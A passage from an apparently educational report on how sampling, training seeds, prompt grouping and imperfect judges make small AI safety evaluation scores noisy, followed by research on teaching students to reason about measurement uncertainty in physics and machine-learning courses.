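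Small tests can detect large effects. In the earlier DPO example, safe answers rose from 30 to 41 out of 50, a gain of 22 percentage points with a standard error of 8.8 and a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 39. The choice of prompts alone would rarely produce a gain that large.

The 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve, but the curve fits badly when there are few results. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of evaluations with known true rates. On 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which standard software can calculate with one line of code. For 90 safe answers out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 83% to 94%, while the usual one runs from 84%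 to 96%.

That correction hardly matters for a score of 90 out of 100, but matters a great deal for a perfect score. If all 100 answers are safe, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the learner had proved that the model never fails. Yet a model that answers 3% of such requests unsafely would still have about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of passing all 100, and one with a 1% failure rate would have a 37% chance. So a learner who finds no unsafe answers can reasonably rule out failure rates well above 3%, but not a rate near 3%, which would mean 30,000 unsafe answers in a million similar requests. Vidgen and colleagues found perfect scores for two of the 15 models they tested, Claude 2.1 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, but warn that such a score only means that the test found no risks.

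### The same prompts before and after

Learners normally give both models the same 100 prompts, which lets them do a better analysis by comparing the answers prompt by prompt. Suppose 12 prompts went from an unsafe answer to a safe one and 4 went the other way. Both models answered 78 of the remaining 84 prompts safely and the other 6 unsafely.

Only the 16 prompts that changed bear on whether training helped. If it had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance of 12 or more heads in 16 tosses is

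(1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1)/65,536 ≈ 0.038

where the numbers on top count the ways to get 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 heads. Doubling this, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.08. Statisticians call the calculation an exact McNemar test. By the common convention that a p-value must be below 0.05, the gain isn't statistically significant.

The p-value depends on how many prompts changed in each direction, not just on the two totals. If 8 prompts had improved and none had got worse, it would be 0.008. If 18 had improved and 10 had got worse, it would be 0.18. Each pattern produces 82 and then 90 safe answers, so a learner who saves only her totals can't tell a fairly convincing result from a weak one.

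Miller recommends a paired standard error, which uses the same information. Each prompt scores +1 if its answer became safe, −1 if it became unsafe and 0 if nothing changed. With 12 improvements and 4 losses, the standard error of the average is

√[(0.16 − 0.08²)/100] ≈ 3.9 points

The gain is still 8 points, and its interval now runs from about 0.3 to 15.7, which just excludes zero, although the exact test gave a p-value of 0.08. The bell curve is a rough approximation when only 16 answers changed, while the exact test tends to be conservative. A learner whose result is significant under one reasonable method but not another should call it borderline and report the counts of 12 and 4.

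### How many prompts would be enough

Power is the probability that an experiment detects a real effect of a given size. Suppose training raises the true safe rate from 82% to 90%. With 100 separate prompts for each model, the learner would need to measure a gain of about 9.6 points for her interval to exclude zero, so the power would be only about 37%. If 100 learners ran the experiment and only those with significant results wrote them up, nearly all of the reported gains would be larger than the true 8 points.

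For an 80% chance of detecting the gain, each model needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.82 × 0.18 + 0.90 × 0.10]/0.08² ≈ 290 prompts

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. If the learner used the same prompts for both models and the answers changed in the proportions above, about 190 prompts would be enough. Smaller effects require many more prompts, because the formula divides by the square of the gain. To detect a rise from 82% to 86% without pairing, she would need about 1,300 prompts per model. Miller calculates that a paired example with a 3-point difference needs 969 questions, and suggests that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000.

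Most safety tests are far smaller, and noise affects professional researchers' results too. Beyer and colleagues calculate that an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts could have a true success rate anywhere from 42% to 58%. They add that key results in a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues would have been inconclusive on public datasets alone. They accept that small samples are useful for trying out ideas when computing power is scarce, which is usually what a learner does with an afternoon. But they want researchers to save their main claims for the full test.

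### Another training seed

All of these calculations treat the two models as fixed and ask what other prompts might have shown. But a different training seed would have produced a different model. Suppose that a method's true safe rate varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 4 points. If each of the two models comes from one training run, the standard error of the difference becomes

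√(4.87² + 4² + 4²) ≈ 7.5 points

and the interval for the 8-point gain widens to between about −7 and +23. If the learner downloaded the starting model and trained only the other one, just one of the 4² terms applies.

| Prompts per model | Training runs in the comparison | Standard error of the gain, unpaired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | None (both models treated as fixed) | 4.9 points |
| 100 | One, for the second model only | 6.3 points |
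| 100 | One for each model | 7.5 points |
| 1,000 | One for each model | 5.9 points |
| 100 | Five for each model | 5.5 points |

With one seed per model, the standard error would be 5.7 points even with unlimited prompts. Someone deciding whether to release a particular model can ignore this error, because she will release that model and not others trained with different seeds. The error matters for a learner who says "DPO works", because she is generalizing about a method from one training run.

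Four points is plausible for a small model, though probably high. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on ordinary questions and answers, training each version with five seeds, and then gave them 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. The gap between the highest and lowest of five draws from a bell curve averages about 2.3 standard deviations, so a 9-point gap suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. Part of that variation came from random sampling of the models' answers.

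The main finding held despite the noise. Fine-tuning made the model substantially more willing to help with unsafe requests for every combination of model and dataset. A researcher who ran only one seed would have seen this increase but could easily have misestimated its size by several points.

In other experiments, some measures varied more than others. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three ways of teaching refusals to an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model. The rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests differed by at most 2.3 points between seeds. The refusal rate differed by up to 8 points on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to stab a balloon so that it pops. A learner who tracked only the harmful requests would have thought the training much more stable than it was.

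DPO may be among the steadier methods. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which doesn't test safety, scores had standard deviations of only 0.3 to 0.5 points across three seeds. On its own, a standard deviation of 0.4 from three runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.2 to 2.5. But the figures were similarly low for several models and datasets, which makes a large true value unlikely.

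*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five sequences of training steps with three seeds each, and finds that DPO generally reduced sensitivity to the seed. This is probably because every DPO run trains on the same answers, while GRPO runs with different seeds soon produce different answers and receive different rewards. A learner can find the spread for a particular notebook only by training again with other seeds.

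Whether a student sees emergent misalignment can depend on the random seed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the effect replicates in GPT-4o, but that only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently across seeds, and those two were among the largest. A student who sees it in one run of a small open model has shown that it can occur in that model, but a classmate using another seed may not see it.

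### Another answer to the same prompt

The same model can give a safe answer to a request one time and an unsafe answer the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label.

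A learner might conclude that her total could move by 20 points, but most of these changes cancel out. If 80 of her 100 prompts always get a safe answer and the other 20 are coin tosses, her total varies with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.25), or 2.2 points. She also shouldn't add this to the 4.9 points, because the standard formula already includes it. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

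variance of the score = (variance between prompts + average variance between answers to one prompt)/n

The learner can reduce the noise that comes from variation in the model's answers by asking each prompt several times and averaging. In Miller's example, prompts differ so much in difficulty that the probability of success ranges evenly from 0 to 1. The variance between prompts is then 1/12 and the variance between answers to the same prompt averages 1/6, which add up to 1/4. With 100 prompts and one answer to each, the standard error is 5.0 points. It falls to 4.1 with two answers per prompt and to 2.9 with unlimited answers, and only adding prompts can lower it further.

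#### What greedy decoding hides

Greedy decoding, which sets the temperature to zero, seems to remove this variation with less computation. Stanford's students use it for the safety test and generate one answer per prompt.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose, under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!" If the model answers with a single token, "refuse" or "help", then at temperature zero it always gives the more likely answer. A prompt that gets a refusal 60% of the time at normal temperature gets one every time, and one at 40% never does. In the example with evenly spread probabilities, half the prompts score 1 and half score 0. This removes the variance between answers to the same prompt but triples the variance between prompts, from 1/12 to 1/4, so the standard error is still 5.0 points. A learner who reruns her notebook on the same prompts sees the same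 score each time, but a different set of 100 prompts would move it as much as before.

Greedy decoding can also shift the score. If the probability of a safe answer is spread evenly across prompts from one third to 1, people who use the model at normal temperature get safe answers 67% of the time, but an evaluation with greedy decoding gives a score of 75%. That score is accurate only if people also use greedy decoding.

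Greedy decoding is not perfectly repeatable either. In Larsen's experiment, 5% to 12% of requests still got different labels at temperature zero. Larsen attributes this partly to rounding on graphics processors, which can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens is chosen, and partly to the judge, whose errors account for at least 9 of one model's 81 changes.

#### Thirty questions

The best measurements of sampling noise come from mathematics tests. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on three tests, changing only the sampling seed. Two of the tests had 30 and 40 questions, so one more correct answer raised the score by 3.3 or 2.5 points. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The score on 30 independent answers can't have a standard deviation above about 9 points, so the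 upper figure probably describes the gap between a model's best and worst runs.

Equipment also affected scores. One model's score on the 30-question test varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several methods for training small reasoning models under the same conditions, the improvements were entirely within the range of the starting model's random variation. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small.

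#### Rare failures

For safety, the average can also be the wrong thing to measure. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes tests with 100 answers to each prompt, and argues that one to three answers per prompt understate the risk in use. With one answer per prompt, the learner gets the average failure rate right in the long run, but she misses which prompts can fail. If a request gets an unsafe answer 2% of the time, three attempts have only a 6% chance of exposing it. If 100 people make that request, there is an 87% chance at least one gets an unsafe answer.

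### Related prompts and different wording

The standard error shrinks as n grows only if each prompt adds new information. Suppose a learner needs 100 prompts and writes 20 requests, each in five versions. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between scores within a group. With five versions per group and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3. Her 100 prompts therefore give about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the standard error of her 8-point gain rises from 4.9 to 8.4.

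In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how much this matters on a maths test whose problems come from templates with changeable details. Every version had 100 problems.

| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | How often the usual 95% interval contained the true score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
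| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

With ten templates, a 95% confidence interval missed the true value about half the time, and its width didn't reveal the problem. The correlation in these problems was about 0.74. It was only about 0.03 on a programming test with tasks from 12 software projects, so learners can't assume that one standard correction will work for every test.

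SimpleSafetyTests also groups its prompts, with 20 for each of five areas of harm. The grouping doesn't add to a learner's error if she only wants to know about these five areas, because every version of her test contains the same mix. But if she wants to know how the model handles harmful requests in general, she has tried only five kinds, and another 100 prompts about fraud would reveal little about cyberattacks. Qiu similarly warns that the formula can fit well even when the real cause is a changing mix of subjects.

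Wording can affect whether a model refuses, even when the request stays the same. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that most tests of excessive refusal score each prompt separately. These tests can measure how often a model refuses, but not whether a small rewording that keeps the meaning would change its decision. A learner could check this by rewording ten of her prompts and comparing the model's responses.

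The instructions before the prompt can have a larger effect than the training. When Vidgen and colleagues put a few sentences before their prompts telling the models to be careful and respectful, unsafe answers from one model, Wizard-Mega, fell from 50% to 15%. Beyer's team ran the same automated attack on one Llama model with several reasonable set-ups that differed in details such as chat format and numerical precision. The attack succeeded between 71% and 85% of the time, but only 47% when they left out the usual opening instruction.

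These are choices rather than random draws, so averaging won't remove their effect. A learner can remove most of it from the comparison by keeping the choices the same for both models.

### A judge that makes mistakes

A person, or more often a model, labelled each safe answer in the example as safe. When three people labelled the same 3,000 answers for Vidgen's team, all three agreed on 92% of them. The five automatic filters the team tried were right between 72% and 89% of the time. Those filters date from 2023, but Larsen found similar disagreement between newer judges, with Claude 3.5 Haiku and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model giving the same label to 89% of answers.

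It is tempting to think that a judge's mistakes cancel out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show why they don't. Let θ be the true share of safe answers. The judge correctly recognises a share q₁ of the safe answers and a share q₀ of the unsafe ones. It therefore labels as safe q₁θ of all answers correctly and (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) of them wrongly. The measured share p is the sum:

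p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

Now subtract the score before training from the score after. If the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on both models, the final term cancels:

measured gain = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × true gain

The factor in brackets is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. A judge that recognises 95% of safe answers and 80% of unsafe ones has a J of 0.75, so a true gain of 8 points would appear as 6. If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, its mistakes make training look less effective than it was.

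If a learner divides her measured 8 points by 0.75 to get 10.7, she must also divide the standard error, which rises from 4.9 to 6.5, so her evidence that training helped is no stronger than before. She would also need to estimate q₀ and q₁ by labelling answers by hand, and those estimates have errors of their own. In one example from Lee and colleagues, getting an interval narrower than 10 points takes about 200 hand-labelled answers, even with unlimited test prompts.

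#### When training changes the mistakes

The problem is worse if the judge makes different mistakes on the two models, which is a real risk when training changes how a model writes. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of answers could raise the share of harmful ones that a judge missed by up to 24 points. Suppose a model gives 20 unsafe answers out of 100 both before and after training. Before training, the judge recognises 95% of the safe answers and misses 4 of the unsafe ones, so the score is 76 + 4, or 80. Training then makes the model's style politer, and the judge misses about 9 of the unsafe answers, so the score rises to 85 even though the model is no safer.

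The mismatch can also reverse a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' answers to biology questions. One judge had a J of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. A correction that used the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign, making the better model appear worse. More test questions would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong estimate.

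#### Twelve ways to instruct a judge

The learner also chooses the judge's instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions with the same definition of harm and had one judge model apply them to the same answers from six models. The measured rate of harmful answers from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rephrasing alone, within the same type of instructions, changed the rate by up to 20.1 points. GPT-4.1's rate changed by only 2.1 points.

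All 12 versions agreed that DeepSeek V3 was the least safe of the six models, so large differences were consistent across versions. Rankings in the middle were less consistent. When Zhang repeatedly resampled the test prompts, at least two versions disagreed in 84% of the samples about whether GLM-5 or Claude Sonnet was safer. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which instructions were most accurate.

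Much of the movement came from copyright requests, whose rate moved by 39.6 points, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. It is hard to say whether a loose paraphrase of a song does any harm, and Larsen also found copyright requests the least stable. SimpleSafetyTests contains no copyright requests, so a learner who rewords her judge's instructions may see a smaller change. She should still use the same wording for both models and save it with her results.

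Even with fixed instructions, the judge's accuracy can change when training changes the style of the answers. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model, which requires hand-labeling answers from both before and after training. A short check gives only a rough estimate of how often the judge catches unsafe answers, because only the unsafe answers in the sample count toward it. If she finds ten and the judge catches eight, the standard error of that 80% is about 13 percentage points. She would probably notice if the judge missed most of the unsafe answers, but not if its miss rate rose from 20% to 30%.

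## What beginners misread in varying measurements, and what teaching changes it

A learner will calculate an error bar only if she suspects that her score could have come out differently. Most people, including researchers trained in statistics, underestimate how much a score could vary. Some kinds of teaching seem to help, but the evidence comes from physics students, not from people who fine-tune language models.

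### The law of small numbers

In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1971) gave a questionnaire to psychologists at two professional meetings. One question described an experiment on 20 people that confirmed the researcher's theory with a significant result, z = 2.23. The psychologists had to estimate how likely another ten people were to give a significant result on their own, using a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the expected direction.

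The median answer was 85%. A reasonable answer is about 48%, and only 9 of the 84 psychologists said anything between 40% and 60%.

The value z is the number of standard errors between the result and zero. If the true effect is the same size as the measured one, a sample half as large gives an average z of 2.23/√2, or 1.58. The one-tailed test requires 1.645, so the second experiment would fail slightly more often than it succeeds. For 85% to be right, the true effect would have to be about 1.7 times the measured one, and the question contains no evidence of that. Doubts about the theory would be a reason to estimate less than 48%.

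Suppose a learner tests a model before and after training, using 200 prompts each time, and the share of safe answers rises from 82% to 90%. The difference is statistically significant (z is about 2.3). She then repeats the comparison with 100 new prompts for each version. Even if training really adds eight points, she has only about a 50% chance of getting another significant result.

The law of large numbers guarantees that a very large random sample will closely resemble the population it comes from. Tversky and Kahneman's "Belief in the Law of Small Numbers" describes people who expect the same of small samples. In one of its examples, the average IQ of children in a city is 100, and a researcher picks 50 of them at random. The first has an IQ of 150. The expected average for all 50 is 101, because the other 49 should still average 100. Many people say 100, as if the later children had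 to make up for the first. A learner makes the same mistake if she thinks a lucky first seed makes an unlucky second one more likely.

#### Explaining noise

The psychologists also advised an imaginary doctoral student who had measured many variables in 40 animals and found one surprising effect, with t = 2.70 (t is similar to z but is used for small samples). Of the 75 who answered, 66 told him to repeat the study, typically with 20 animals. A repeat of that size would give him only slightly more than an even chance of a significant result.

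They then learned that he had followed this advice and got t = 1.24, an effect in the same direction and about two-thirds as large. Twenty-six would have reported the finding as tentative, and 21 wanted more animals. The most popular choice, with 30 votes, was to look for an explanation of the difference between the two groups of animals. Tversky and Kahneman call this choice "indefensible", since the difference was only about half a standard error and needed no explanation.

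A learner could easily look for the cause of a difference before checking whether it could be chance. Suppose training raises the safe rate by eight points on one set of 100 prompts and by three on another. She may ask whether the second set has more prompts about fraud, or whether the judge handles them differently. But the five-point difference has a standard error of about seven points, so she should first assume it is chance.

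This matters for debugging too. The earlier fall from 30 to 19 safe answers out of 50 was 22 percentage points, with a standard error of about 10, so it was worth investigating. A fall from 30 to 27 would not have been worth investigating, but a learner with a list of possible bugs would probably find something to blame. Tversky and Kahneman think the belief lasts because people who find a cause for every discrepancy never see chance at work, so research experience is unlikely to correct them.

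Some of the students who timed pendulums skewed their work because they wanted to confirm a formula, but belief in the law of small numbers doesn't depend on wanting a particular result. Someone who holds that belief will drop even a theory she likes after one weak replication.

A small, unrepresentative group of psychologists answered the questionnaire from intuition more than 50 years ago. Still, the mathematical psychologists among them did about as badly as the others, so programmers and doctoral researchers who enter AI safety shouldn't count on their mathematics to help them avoid the same mistakes unless they do the calculation.

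### One reading, or one of many

Physics teachers have studied a more basic misunderstanding. *First-Year Physics Students' Perceptions of the Quality of Experimental Measurements* (Allie, Buffler and colleagues, 1998) introduced a questionnaire about an experiment in which a ball rolls down a slope and students measure how far it travels as it falls. Students say how often they would repeat the measurement, what they would report and how they would compare two sets of results, and they explain each choice.

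The Cape Town and York researchers later sorted the answers into two views of measurement. In the point view, a single careful reading can give the true value, and readings differ because somebody made a mistake. *The development of first year physics students' ideas about measurement* (Buffler, Allie and Lubben, 2001) describes this as reasoning from individual measurements alone. In the set view, each reading only approximates the true value, so the readings have to be considered together, using their average and spread.

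The same questions apply to a safety score. In this invented example, a learner trains a model five times, using a different random seed each time, and gets 79, 84, 88, 88 and 91 safe answers out of 100.

| Question | Point view | Set view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why train more than once? | To catch a run that went wrong | To estimate the average more precisely |
| What should she report? | 88, because it came up twice | An average of 86 and a standard deviation of about 5 |
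| Another method also averages 86, but its scores run from 70 to 97. Which is better? | They are equally good | The first is more predictable |
| A third method averages 88, with the same spread as the first. Is it better? | Yes, by two points | Five seeds each can't separate them |

Someone who runs several seeds may still hold the point view. If she discards the 79 as a bad run and keeps the 91, she has used the extra runs to search for one that "worked".

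The point view is common among new physics students. Allie, Buffler and colleagues report in *Teaching Measurement in the Introductory Physics Laboratory* that most students arrive at university with it, and that many look for the correct value among scattered readings, for instance by picking one that recurs. Georgopoulos found mainly point reasoning among Greek students who answered similar questions in *First-Year Physics Students' Perceptions of the Quality of Experimental Measurements*.

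Software may encourage the point view more than a stopwatch does. A notebook with a fixed seed and greedy decoding prints nearly the same score every time, so a learner may never see how much the score varies across prompts or training runs.

Point reasoning is sometimes appropriate. Pollard, Werth and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a course transformation on students’ reasoning about measurement uncertainty*, note that experts also investigate outliers, which can reveal a fault in the equipment. If four seeds score between 84 and 91 and a fifth scores 3, the learner should check whether that run crashed before averaging the scores.

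### What beginners in machine learning find hard

Computing education researchers have studied beginners in machine learning more directly, but have mostly looked at other difficulties. In *Can You Teach Me To Machine Learn?*, Sulmont, Patitsas and Cooperstock (2019) interviewed ten instructors who taught the subject to people without a background in computing or statistics, such as psychologists and journalists. The instructors said that students overestimated what machine learning could do and underestimated how many human decisions it involves. One instructor's students were surprised that a person has to decide when to stop tuning a model.

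A learner with this misconception would read 90 safe answers as a fact about DPO and overlook the choices that came with her notebook.

*What Is Hard about Teaching Machine Learning to Non-Majors?*, a companion paper by Sulmont, Cooperstock and Patitsas based on the same interviews, reports that instructors found the steps of an algorithm easy to teach and the comparison of models hard. Students who can already program can also have this difficulty. Sulmont and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Niklas Lavesson of a master's course, in which the 30 students found writing the algorithms the easiest part. They struggled to compare algorithms through experiments and statistical tests, and felt more comfortable comparing them in theory. The ARENA participants who asked for help with statistical significance may have had similar trouble.

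Kross and Guo (2019) report a related problem in *Practitioners Teaching Data Science in Industry and Academia*. The teachers they studied, in industry and universities, had difficulty getting students used to living with uncertainty in data analysis.

Interviews with teachers show what teachers notice, which may differ from what students believe. Sulmont's interviews lasted 21 minutes on average, and the team didn't question students or watch a class. Skripchuk and colleagues (2022) instead examined students' work in *Identifying Common Errors in Open-Ended Machine Learning Projects*, covering more than 2,500 cells of notebook code from 19 team projects by 63 advanced undergraduates. Zimmermann, Allin and Zhang (2023) followed up in *Common Errors in Machine Learning Projects* by examining 30 final reports from another undergraduate course. They identified problem areas including the choice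 of training settings, nonsensical outputs and data leakage, in which information from the test data influences the model.

Leakage and noise can combine to produce a false improvement. Suppose a learner tries ten values of β, tests each model on her 100 prompts and reports the best score. If all ten values are equally good, and chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 4 points, the best score will be about 6 points too high on average. She could avoid this by choosing β on one set of prompts and reporting the score on another.

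Studies of code and reports are good at finding leakage, because it leaves traces in the work. They are less likely to find cases where a learner reads too much into a noisy score. The code can be correct and the score accurate, and the only mistake may be the sentence written below the score, "DPO made the model safer."

One instructor Sulmont interviewed noticed that students blamed bugs on their programming rather than their understanding of machine learning. The instructor welcomed this because it kept them from getting discouraged, but it could also give them a reason to dismiss every surprising result as a bug.

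### Compare, decide, measure again

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that statistics students might learn about chance by repeatedly drawing samples and watching them vary, but they were far from certain it would work. *Teaching critical thinking* (Holmes, Wieman and Bonn, 2015) describes a more demanding exercise in a first-year university physics lab, where students had to compare measurements each week, decide what to do about any difference, and act on that decision.

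In one of the first sessions, students made two sets of measurements and calculated

(first value − second value) / uncertainty of the difference

The students then planned how to measure more precisely, discussed the plan with other groups and measured again. Later they compared data with physical models in a similar way. A small mismatch could mean that the model was right or that the uncertainties were too large to reveal a problem, while a large one could mean a faulty measurement or model. Students earned marks for making these comparisons and acting on them. The teachers gradually withdrew the instructions, and by weeks 16 and 17 the students got the same instructions as the comparison group, who had taken the course a year earlier.

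For a rise from 82 to 90 safe answers out of 100, dividing the difference by its uncertainty gives about 8/4.9, or 1.6. A student in this course would have learned to treat such a figure as a reason to measure more precisely, which here means testing more prompts.

Each group had about 130 students. The researchers scored what they wrote in their lab books and, in the second year, their reports.

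| What students wrote | Comparison group | Trained group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed or made improvements to their method, end of first year | Almost none | Over half |
| Noticed that their data disagreed with the model, week 17 | About a fifth | Over three-quarters |
| Correctly explained the disagreement, second-year lab | 10% | 40% |

Holmes and colleagues report that the trained students were 12 times as likely to propose or make improvements. Because very few comparison students did so, a handful more would have changed that ratio a lot. It is safer to say that over half of the trained students did, compared with almost none of the comparison students, which is still a very large effect.

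The second-year result is unusual because the habit persisted after both the teachers and the experiments changed. But only about a third of the students went on to that lab, and they may have been the most enthusiastic. The instructions for both groups also included a hint that the model might need changing.

The change took time. In week 2, nearly all the trained students followed the instruction to improve their measurements, but few in either group noticed that the model didn't fit. Many of the trained students wrote that they wanted better data to get closer agreement. A learner who works through a single notebook with the right instructions might therefore measure carefully but trust the expected answer as much as before.

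Holmes and colleagues didn't assign students at random, so something else may have differed between the two years. The groups did equally well on tests of physics concepts, and an ordinary difference between classes is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. A bigger concern is that the trained students had spent months earning marks for writing down comparisons, while some students in the other group may have discussed the same problems without recording them. According to Pollard and colleagues, a redesigned course at Cornell also led more students to consider uncertainty when deciding whether to trust a result. This is encouraging but doesn't replicate the main effects.

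A physics student in this lab can improve her measurement of gravity but can't change gravity, whereas someone learning fine-tuning can also change the model she is measuring. She can improve her measurement by adding prompts, training with more seeds or checking the judge's labels. But she can also adjust the learning rate until the score goes up, and feel that she is following the same cycle. A course that copied the lab's method would have to separate changing the model from improving the measurement, for example by having learners stop changing the model before they start improving the test.

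### Predict before you watch

A much easier change is to have students write down what they expect before they see a result. Crouch, Fagen and colleagues tested this in *Classroom Demonstrations* (2004), using seven demonstrations in a Harvard physics course for 133 students preparing for medical school. In one, a rubber ball and a ball of putty each hit a bowling pin, and the question was which would knock it over.

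Each weekly section either skipped the demonstration or saw it in one of three ways. Some students only watched and heard the explanation, some recorded a prediction first, and some recorded a prediction first and also discussed what they saw with classmates. The sections rotated through these arrangements. At the end of the term, 122 students answered questions about all seven situations.

| Arrangement | Correct outcome | Correct explanation | Class time |
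| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No demonstration | 61% | 22% | 0 min |
| Watched | 70% | 24% | 11 min |
| Predicted, then watched | 77% | 30% | 13 min |
| Predicted, watched and discussed | 82% | 32% | 21 min |

Students who only watched a demonstration were hardly better at explaining the physics than students who hadn't seen it. In a 2006 talk, Crouch and colleagues cite Pamela Kraus's 1997 doctoral thesis, which similarly found that seeing a demonstration made students somewhat better at predicting its outcome but didn't improve their understanding.

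The case for prediction is weaker than the table suggests, because Crouch and colleagues compared each arrangement with no demonstration, while a teacher who already shows demonstrations needs to know whether predicting is better than watching. Students who predicted explained the physics correctly 6 points more often than those who watched, but the standard error was about 4.5 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger when both groups that predicted are combined. They got the outcome right about 9 points more often than the watchers, with a standard error of 3.8, and the explanation about 7 points more often, which is borderline. These standard errors were also calculated as if all 854 answers were independent, although the same 122 students gave seven each.

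The rotation is a strength because each student took part in every arrangement about equally often. Absent students counted as having seen no demonstration, which could make the no-demonstration group look weaker, but this doesn't affect the comparison between predicting and watching.

Part of the benefit may come from students seeing their own predictions fail, as most did. Only 26% of predictions were correct in the second arrangement and 41% in the third. At the end of term, students still explained the physics correctly less than a third of the time.

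Someone who runs the cells of a finished notebook in order is mostly watching a demonstration. Writing down a prediction first would take her about two minutes, as it did in the physics class. But if somebody chose the exercise because the safety score rises, she will nearly always be right to predict a rise, and she will learn little. The result is more likely to surprise her if she predicts how much the score will change with a new random seed.

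### A course rebuilt around uncertainty

Teachers at the University of Colorado Boulder redesigned an introductory lab course to promote the set view. Pollard and colleagues compared 539 students from the last spring of the old course, in 2017, with 499 from the new one in 2018. All answered the rolling-ball questionnaire at the start and end of term.

In the old course, five of the six activities had students verify a known result, and the new course had no such activities. Students in the new course often used earlier measurements to predict a result, then compared their data with classmates' to decide whether the data agreed. Four of the six new lectures dealt entirely with uncertainty and explained what it meant, whereas the old lectures had emphasised how to calculate it. Much of the lab work remained closely guided, partly because the course depended on 20 to 30 graduate assistants.

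Set reasoning became more common in both courses. When Pollard and colleagues classified each student by all of her answers, the old and new courses looked alike. The courses differed only on particular questions, and those differences didn't all favour the new course.

- **Whether to repeat a measurement.** Set reasoning increased about twice as much in the new course, by an effect size of 0.45 against 0.21. If half the students had used it at the start, these figures would mean rises to about 72% and 60%.
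- **What to report.** Students in the old course increasingly gave just an average, while those in the new one increasingly gave an average and a spread.
- **Which of two data sets is better when the averages are the same.** The old course produced a small but significant shift towards set reasoning, and the new one produced no significant change.
- **Whether two data sets with different averages agree.** The new course improved more, but only because its students started lower, which the researchers couldn't fully explain.

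Most students in the new course took the first questionnaire after a lecture that touched on uncertainty, which makes the starting scores harder to compare. The same professor taught both courses to similar students, but the students weren't randomly assigned. The teachers also changed so much at once that the study can't show which changes helped. The study measured what students wrote about an imaginary experiment, whereas Holmes and colleagues looked at what students did with their own data.

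Petts, Swift and Nightingale, who surveyed first-year students at Durham University, describe measurement uncertainty as a threshold concept, one that students must grasp before they can fully understand measurement. The Colorado answers look less like a single threshold, since many students used set reasoning for one question and point reasoning for another, and most of the overall change came from students who had started out mixing the two. At Cape Town, Allie and colleagues likewise found that most students hadn't fully adopted the set view even after a carefully designed course.

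A learner in a fine-tuning course may train with five seeds and report the average and spread, as she was taught, but then recommend the method with the higher average without looking at the spread. A course that teaches error bars should therefore also give her pairs of results to compare, including some pairs where the data can't show which method is better.

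## A fine-tuning exercise redesigned to teach judgement about noise

Some courses already give students results that neither they nor their teachers can predict. In replication courses, students repeat recent research that may not hold up. In forecasting tournaments, people state probabilities and later find out how accurate they were. Nobody appears to have tested either approach with people learning to fine-tune models, but a DPO exercise could borrow from both.

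### Repeating other people's research

Frank and Saxe (2012), in *Teaching Replication*, criticise two familiar kinds of psychology lab class. In one, students confirm a result everyone already knows. In the other, students invent an experiment in a week or two, and nobody much wants to know the answer. Frank and Saxe had their own students, at Stanford and MIT, repeat recently published experiments. The original researchers had supplied a question and a design, but nobody knew yet whether the result was reliable.

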